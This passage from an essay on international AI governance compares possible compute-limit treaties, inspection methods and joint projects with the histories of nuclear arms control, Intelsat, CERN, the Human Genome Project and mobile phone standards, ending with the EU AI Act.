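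The NPT also did little to slow the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and the limits on American and Soviet weapons came from separate agreements. Under one signed in 1987, the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. Soviet leaders thus accepted the kind of visit that Stalin had refused, but only after four decades and under a very different government.

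Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a monopoly. The nuclear record supports this, but an agreement modelled on the NPT would mainly stop more countries from reaching the frontier. The United States and China are already there, so they would need a separate agreement to slow their own race.

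### How closely AI resembles nuclear technology

Nuclear technology and AI differ in several ways that affect how easily an agreement could control them.

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips and electricity |
| What outsiders can see | Most weapons tests, but not every enrichment plant | Large data centres, but not software |
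| Civilian value at the time of the proposal | Mostly a hope | Already large |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Time before a breach pays off | About a year after seizing a plant, in Baruch's estimate | Months for a training run, hours for stolen weights |

The supply of chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each of the restricted civilian goods that could help a nuclear programme has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that nuclear supplies were easier to control. Belfield's figures are good evidence that the supply of new chips is easier to control, but they do not help inspectors find the millions already sold.

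How many chips inspectors must find depends on the treaty's limit. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed for a year performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP.

At that rate, a country would need the following to break the limit proposed for MAGIC, or MacAskill's higher one. The power estimates assume its chips are as efficient as those in Colossus 2.

| Limit on training compute | Chips running for a year | Power |
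|---|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP (MAGIC) | 79 | 66 kilowatts |
| 10^27 FLOP (MacAskill) | 79,000 | 66 megawatts |

An ordinary office building could house and power the 79 chips needed to break the strict limit, while the 79,000 needed to break the loose one would require a sizeable data centre. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify. Even the loose limit would require good records, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 670,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than eight times the number needed to break that limit. Inspectors would presumably have found some of these chips, but China had not agreed to admit any.

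The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If dangerous training eventually needed very few chips, AI would resemble biological weapons more than nuclear ones. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years after signing it.

Inspectors would also face the problem that troubled Lilienthal's group, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Belfield suggests a registry of chips, usage reports and random audits. An auditor could send a chip a cryptographic puzzle, and a late answer could mean the chip was busy with undeclared training. A government worried about espionage might accept this test because it would reveal nothing about the content of the work. But a chip serving customers would also answer late, so the auditor would need other evidence to distinguish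 the two uses.

Giving all large data centres to a joint project would solve that problem in the way the Atomic Development Authority was meant to, because any large cluster outside the project would be a clear warning. The cost would be far greater than in 1946, when there were no atomic power stations to take over, because companies already sell AI services from these data centres. Two governments also could not settle the matter between themselves, since each would have to pass and enforce laws that bind its own companies.

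A breach could also bring benefits sooner. If a training run takes 100 days, inspectors who matched the IAEA's one-month detection target would still have more than two months to respond. They would have far less time after a theft. Unlike uranium, a model can be copied, and one of 1,400 gigabytes, the size of Kimi K3, takes about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A country might therefore have a lasting reason to cheat.

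### Talks between governments in 2026

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate anything comparable to the Baruch Plan. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account included keeping AI under human control.

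Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Even a written commitment would be hard to verify, since an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's advice or simply approved it.

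The incident channel may be more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed within weeks to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could check most of the other's compliance with its own instruments, without sending inspectors. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a limit on the size of new data centres, which are visible by satellite, but it would not restrict what existing ones do.

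A wider group of six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, and those two countries have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute.

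Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is enough time to write a framework. The UN created its atomic commission in January 1946 and had an approved report by the end of December, but the report had no effect without Soviet support.

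### How a halt could end

Countries that agree to limit AI also have to agree on when the limit should end. Finke considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO that would cap training compute. He surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules deal with a single country leaving early.

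A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race again. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might not accept its verdict. Finke quotes one condition from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Researchers who disagree about the danger now may also disagree about whether such a consensus exists.

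Finke recommends combining these approaches. The cap would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for safe development. The NPT is a partial precedent. It originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. Countries could withdraw from Finke's agreement in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need to be able to restart before an outsider overtook them.

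A short notice period for withdrawal protects members from outsiders but not much from one another, because if the United States or China left, it would already have the data centres it needed. Notice periods can also cause disputes. The NPT requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day, because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal in 1993 just before it took effect.

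A joint project could make the end of a halt more gradual. Governments would first raise the limit for one shared laboratory and keep it unchanged for everyone else. The laboratory could test safety methods on stronger models and give the experts evidence that a complete halt would not produce. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a similar role in explosives research, because it needed to do its own research to recognise illegal work by others.

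Starting with a halt would avoid part of the dispute that defeated the Baruch Plan, because both countries could stop large training runs on the same day, instead of one giving up its advantage while the other kept its weapons. They would still have to decide where to put the laboratory and who could use its models. As with MAGIC, the laboratory would gain from a strict limit on its competitors, so a separate body should decide when to lift it. If a member withdrew, however much notice it gave, its researchers could take home everything they had learned.

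## Lessons from joint projects, public goods and technical standards

One country can solve some shared problems alone, but others persist if any country neglects its part. Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other cases, in which the result depends on the largest contribution or on the smallest. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to problems between countries. These distinctions help to show which parts of AI development a joint project could improve and which need a rule that binds everyone.

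### How separate efforts combine

How much pollution falls depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Suppose three countries share the air, and every $1 billion that any of them spends on cleaning it brings each of them $0.4 billion in benefits. If each spends $10 billion, each receives $12 billion in benefits, for a net gain of $2 billion. But if one country spends nothing while the other two still spend $10 billion each, it gains $8 billion. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others.

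Protection from an asteroid depends only on the best effort, because one spacecraft that pushes it off course protects everyone. If the spacecraft costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to each of three countries, they should build it together, but none would build it alone. If it were worth $15 billion to one country, that country would build it alone if necessary, and the others could pay nothing.

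Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with an island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall. If two stretches are 4 metres high and one is 2 metres, the sea comes in over the low one. Suppose each metre of protection is worth $5 million to every owner and costs $3 million per stretch. The owner of the low stretch can spend $6 million to raise it to 4 metres and get another $10 million of protection. If he can't afford it, either neighbour would gain by paying the full $6 million for him, but would gain nothing by raising their own stretch.

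In theory, people free-ride least when the weakest effort decides the result and most when the best one does. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved in turn, and the results strongly agreed with the theory. Cooperation is harder when nobody can see what the others have done. In a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people chose their efforts simultaneously, and the lowest effort in every group soon fell to the minimum allowed. Most pairs who kept the same partner across rounds settled on the maximum. Three leading AI companies might find it easier to trust one another than several dozen would.

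### Which parts of AI fit each case

The highest capability that language models reach depends only on the most successful development effort, and the resulting model can serve everyone its owner admits. Public goods theory predicts that developers will be reluctant to pay for such a good, but AI companies compete to pay for it because they can refuse access to anyone who doesn't buy it. A joint project is therefore easier to justify as a way to widen access than as a way to get the model built.

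In safety research, evidence about how models behave accumulates from many studies, so more researchers produce more of it. A reliable method for aligning powerful models would be more like the asteroid spacecraft, since one laboratory could find it and publish it for everyone. But the method would protect people only if developers used it, and some might consider it too slow or expensive.

Preventing a catastrophe that any developer could cause is close to the problem of the sea wall. Suppose that two careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one, a careless developer has a 10 per cent chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

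1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 11.8%.

Halving the risk from both careful developers lowers the total only to 10.9 per cent, whereas halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to 6.9 per cent. A very safe joint laboratory would therefore achieve little unless it replaced the careless developer or helped it to improve.

This conclusion depends on whether a good AI system could stop a bad one. If the most capable model could reliably detect and block attacks by weaker models, the best single project would protect everyone, and a large lead for a careful project would be very valuable. But an attacker may need only one undefended target, so it would be unwise to count on such protection.

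Barrett treats mutual restraint as a separate problem, in which countries have to refrain from doing something rather than supply something. Restraint in AI is harder than building a sea wall because a developer that slows down might lose customers to one that doesn't, a risk that an owner who builds a high wall doesn't face.

### Intelsat

Intelsat is the best example of several governments jointly building a commercially valuable technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States chose to share satellite communications even though it had the money and technology to proceed alone. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellites, but these would mainly have served the profitable routes between rich countries.

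In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some public directors, to work with other countries on a global satellite communications system. The United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to cause delay and demand one vote per country. It signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964. A permanent agreement replaced it nine years later.

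| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| American share of the vote | About 60%, with a floor of 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Separate satellite systems | Forbidden | Allowed through a set procedure |

Each country's voting share depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included long-distance domestic calls, and calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 per cent. Later members could together hold at most 17 per cent of the votes, which would have reduced the American share to 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9 per cent, slightly below the guaranteed floor. The more commonly quoted starting share of 61 per cent fits the floor better, since 61 × 0.83 = 50.6.

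For the fourteen most important kinds of decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members, which meant winning over at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a contract but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

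Countries invested in the system and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits, free use of Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Each country's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. Comsat paid competing companies to build Intelsat's satellites, which kept some of the benefits of competition under a single owner.

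Intelsat moved quickly, launching its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, eight months after the agreement, and reaching worldwide coverage in 1969. But Comsat had ordered Early Bird before the other countries signed, so the agreement was only partly responsible for it. This suggests that a joint AI project would start sooner if it took over work already under way than if it waited for members to design everything together.

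Intelsat had almost no competition for international satellite traffic for over a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small. Domestic satellites began to compete in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and poor countries benefited too because it had to charge everyone the same. Rich countries then lost interest in supporting the arrangement, partly because the Cold War had ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

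An AI project could start with a temporary agreement among a small group, as Intelsat did. But the Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position when they renegotiated. If a joint project built AGI, the host country might be far stronger by the time members renegotiated and have no reason to give up votes. Forethought recognises that the United States might be less willing to make such a bargain if it expected its dominance to grow. Allies that help make advanced chips would have leverage that Europe lacked in 1964, but only while the project still needed more chips.

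Satellites were also easier to share safely than frontier models would be, because armed forces built their own classified systems and left Intelsat to carry mostly civilian traffic. A frontier model that helps a company write software can also help an army break into a network, so its owners cannot separate civilian from military use as easily.

### CERN

CERN, the precedent behind the phrase "CERN for AI", has no product to sell. Its member countries pay in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the total. Members contributed roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs in 2024, about as much as Anthropic was spending on chips and data centres every two weeks in the summer of 2026.

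CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Anyone can read its physics papers, and in 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web. Access to the machines is more restricted but extends beyond member states. The United States, which is not a member, contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and sends many physicists to work there. But CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, and hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their access.

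European physicists and officials began campaigning for a joint laboratory in 1949. Twelve countries signed the treaty creating CERN in 1953, and in November 1959 the laboratory started the Proton Synchrotron, briefly the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. Brookhaven, an American laboratory, started a slightly more powerful one the following year and used it to make three discoveries that won Nobel Prizes. CERN did not make a Nobel-winning discovery until 1983. Good equipment did not immediately make up for the Americans' greater experience, just as ample compute was not enough for Apertus to match Kimi K2.5.

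Later machines took even longer. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first collisions took place in 2009. Physicists can wait 15 years to study the Higgs boson because its properties don't change, but a language model planned on that timetable would be out of date before anyone trained it.

Steady funding is the feature of CERN most worth copying. In the early 1990s the United States began building a collider in Texas larger than CERN's, mostly at its own expense. Congress cancelled it in 1993 as the expected cost rose, after spending about $2 billion. The Large Hadron Collider also went over budget, but no single parliament could cancel it, and CERN covered much of the overrun by borrowing and cutting other work. The same protection might be dangerous for an AI project, because it may also make the project hard to stop if it becomes unsafe.

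CERN's ATLAS and CMS teams compete with each other while sharing an accelerator that is too expensive to duplicate. A joint AI laboratory could similarly divide its chips among competing teams.

The comparison with CERN fails mainly because frontier models have commercial value. When CERN announces a new particle, Germany loses nothing if Japanese physicists learn about it the same day. Countries in a joint AI project would want their own companies to have the model first, and they would argue about who got the factories, jobs and profits. A frontier model would also be worth stealing, so the project could not publish everything as a physics laboratory can.

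### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international public consortium, began in 1990 and planned to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 a new company called Celera announced that it would do the work in three years. The consortium brought its own target forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft before then. The two sides published drafts in the same week of February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the consortium announced in April 2003 that it had finished.

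Laboratories in the public consortium had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours, while Celera used contracts to restrict use of its data on genes that only it had sequenced. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, even though they lasted two years at most.

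Celera's terms do not look especially harsh. Academic scientists could use the data for non-commercial research without charge. Universities that wanted fuller access paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year. But anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of Celera's genes had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid because they did not want to wait for the public consortium, even though they knew it would soon release the same information.

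The restrictions covered 1,682 of the 27,882 genes known when Williams did the study. By 2009, these genes had appeared in an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. These raw differences exaggerate the damage because public researchers had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, such as the one for Huntington's disease. The estimate of 20 to 30 per cent adjusts for how much scientists had already written about each gene.

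Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public consortium sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year. Publications about each group rose once its genes became public. This is good evidence that the restrictions themselves discouraged research. Williams cites a study of genetically engineered mice that found an effect of similar size. Once researchers could use the mice freely, papers about them received 20 to 40 per cent more citations.

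Celera may still have done more good than harm. As Williams points out, the prospect of charging for its data may have drawn Celera into the race, and many observers credited its arrival with speeding up the public consortium. A rough calculation shows how little acceleration would have been enough. Celera's restrictions lasted for about

1,047 × 1 + 635 × 2 = 2,317

gene-years. Suppose that a year of restrictions on a gene is as bad as a year without its sequence. Celera then made up for the restrictions if it brought forward the sequencing of the other 26,200 genes by an average of about a month. Some of the harm lasted after the restrictions ended, but even if all of Celera's genes had been useless for eight years, the break-even point would only be about six months. The public consortium moved its completion date forward by two years, though better sequencing machines might have allowed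 some of that anyway.

The race also led the consortium, which had planned to produce a nearly perfect sequence, to release an incomplete draft sooner and then spend two more years correcting it. This was probably sensible, since scientists could use a draft with gaps and it was unlikely to harm anyone. But an AI company that releases a model early and fixes it later exposes its users and others to the faults in the meantime.

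A public AI laboratory could publish quickly, as the Human Genome Project consortium did. Quick publication limited how long Celera, the consortium's private rival, could charge for each gene, and open-weight models now put similar pressure on the prices of closed ones. But the consortium could do this only because it was at least as capable as Celera. A public laboratory several years behind the frontier would have much less influence on prices or access.

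The Human Genome Project had a fixed target. Once the public sequence was complete, Celera had no newer human genome to sell. AI companies keep producing better models, so a public laboratory would have to keep developing new ones indefinitely to compete. Faster sequencing was also almost entirely beneficial, whereas faster AI development leaves less time for safety research.

### One mobile phone standard or several

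Companies can share a technical standard without merging. Europe's experience with mobile phones is the usual example, although in the 1980s the United States had a single standard while European countries used various incompatible systems. European customers often could not use their phones abroad. European telecommunications authorities set up a group in 1982 to design a common digital system, called GSM, and operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to adopt it.

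Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, describe how the American government took the opposite approach to digital phones. It auctioned radio frequencies and let operators choose their own technology, so four standards competed. By the end of 1993, Europe had more than a million GSM users. The United States did not finish its first big auction until March 1995, by which time every European country had at least one GSM operator.

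A common standard was only one reason for Europe's lead in digital mobile phones. The United States auctioned spectrum late, and *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) adds that it already had cheap and reliable wired telephones, so customers had less need for a digital mobile. Comparing more countries can help separate these influences.

Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, studied mobile phone use in 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. In their more detailed analyses, the ratio of people with a phone to potential users without one grew about 6 to 7 per cent a year more slowly in countries with competing analogue systems than in countries with a single system. By that estimate, a country that would reach 10 per cent of potential users after five years with one system would reach about 7.4 per cent with competing systems.

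The evidence is less solid than that result suggests. The effect of competing analogue systems disappeared when the analysis allowed early differences between countries to persist. The estimates for digital systems also favoured a single standard, but their margin of error was large because only eight countries had more than one. Gruber and Verboven found clearer evidence that competition between digital operators increased the use of mobile phones. Europe's success may therefore owe as much to competition between operators as to its single standard.

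*Entry, standards and competition* (2005) found that standardisation brought digital phones to market sooner and spread them faster. But operators sharing a standard competed less aggressively on price than operators with different ones, so customers could benefit from a common standard and still pay more for each call.

Competition also gave a newer technology time to prove itself. Qualcomm's CDMA, one of the four American standards, could usually fit more calls than GSM into the same range of frequencies. A worldwide rule requiring GSM might have kept CDMA off the market. Instead, engineers used its methods in both main standards for the next generation of phones. One of these was WCDMA, Europe's choice to succeed GSM, which drew much of its technology from CDMA even though GSM had more users.

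Early subscriber figures were a poor guide to which mobile standard would win. Europe chose WCDMA before the equipment was ready, and in January 2003 it had about 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while its American competitor had almost 32 million. WCDMA later overtook its competitor, and nearly all operators adopted a common standard from the GSM side for the next generation.

### Why a common standard can slow research

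*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) offers a reason why companies may keep separate standards even when a shared one would be cheaper. If two companies share a standard, each can use the other's improvements, so both have less reason to pay for research. With separate standards, a company that makes a breakthrough can demand better terms when the two eventually agree to share it.

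In their model, a company that wants a probability *p* of success has to spend *p*²/2 on research. Suppose success by either company is worth 0.5 to each of them under a common standard. Each then chooses a one in three chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 per cent. If they instead have separate standards, and a sole winner can negotiate for 0.6 and leave the other with 0.4, each chooses a 40 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 64 per cent.

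This advantage has to outweigh the cost of running two systems in the meantime. Cabral and Salant show that companies prefer to wait if that cost is small and the leader would not earn much more than the other company before they reach an agreement. Society also benefits if customers lose little from the delay. Phone customers lost fairly little, because they could call one another across networks whichever technology they used.

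Japan and Europe settled on standards for high-definition television very early, while the United States let different designs compete for a time and ended up with a better, digital system. This suggests that governments should let researchers develop several tests for dangerous AI behaviour before making one compulsory. Waiting is riskier with AI, however, because developers may cause serious harm while researchers are still comparing tests. A regulator could require an adequate test immediately and let companies replace it with a better one.

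### Common standards for separate AI developers

AI companies can standardise three things while still building separate models. They can agree on interfaces, so that the same software works with any of their models. They can report incidents and safety measures in the same format. They can also use the same tests, with the same instructions, number of attempts and access to tools, so that outsiders can compare the results.

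Interface standards have spread fastest. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to files and other software, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation in December 2025. A common interface makes it easier for customers to switch to another developer, although instructions written for one model may still work badly with another.

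Common tests are hard to standardise because developers can tune their models to published questions. A good standard would therefore fix the method, keep the questions secret and have an independent body run the tests.

Several standards cover how companies manage risk. The best-known international one, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023, and the American government published a voluntary framework earlier that year. Neither sets a maximum level of danger for a model, so a company can follow a careful procedure and still conclude that a very risky release is acceptable.

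Europe has gone further by attaching standards to law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU regulates uses of AI by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

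Developers of the largest general-purpose models can show that they comply with EU rules by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's technology department, explains who must manage the risks. Each developer has to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. It must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The White House Accord divides the work in a similar way, so a company could use the same organisation to meet much of both. The code does not limit the pace of development either.

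The standards for high-risk uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, have taken much longer. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. On October 19, 2026, the Commission announced EN 18286, a quality management standard and the first that companies can use to show they comply with the act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That took more than three years, which is a long time in AI but shorter than the nine years between the first GSM meeting and the first commercial GSM networks.

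The EU also postponed some of the AI Act's requirements, partly because the standards were late. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that most high-risk uses now have until December 2, 2027, to comply, 16 months longer than before. The rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. The act will not apply in full until 2028.

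Who writes a standard can matter as much as how long the writing takes. The European body that completed GSM weighted companies' votes by their European sales, which favoured European manufacturers and left Qualcomm with little say. AI companies could use a similar advantage to get tests that their own models already pass. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

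Phone companies had a strong reason to follow GSM, because customers valued a phone that worked abroad and larger production runs made equipment cheaper. An AI company gets similar benefits from a common interface but much less from a strict safety limit, which may reduce its sales while mostly benefiting other people. Barrett's distinction between coordination and mutual restraint applies here. Companies usually want to join a technical standard once most others have adopted it, but they may be tempted to break a safety limit because everyone else is keeping it.

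Governments and large customers could give developers more reason to meet a safety standard by refusing to buy from those that fail it. Cloud companies could refuse to rent them chips, and insurers could charge them more. These measures would put the most pressure on careless developers, whose precautions matter most, but they would not stop a company that owned its chips and sold mainly in countries that ignored the standard.
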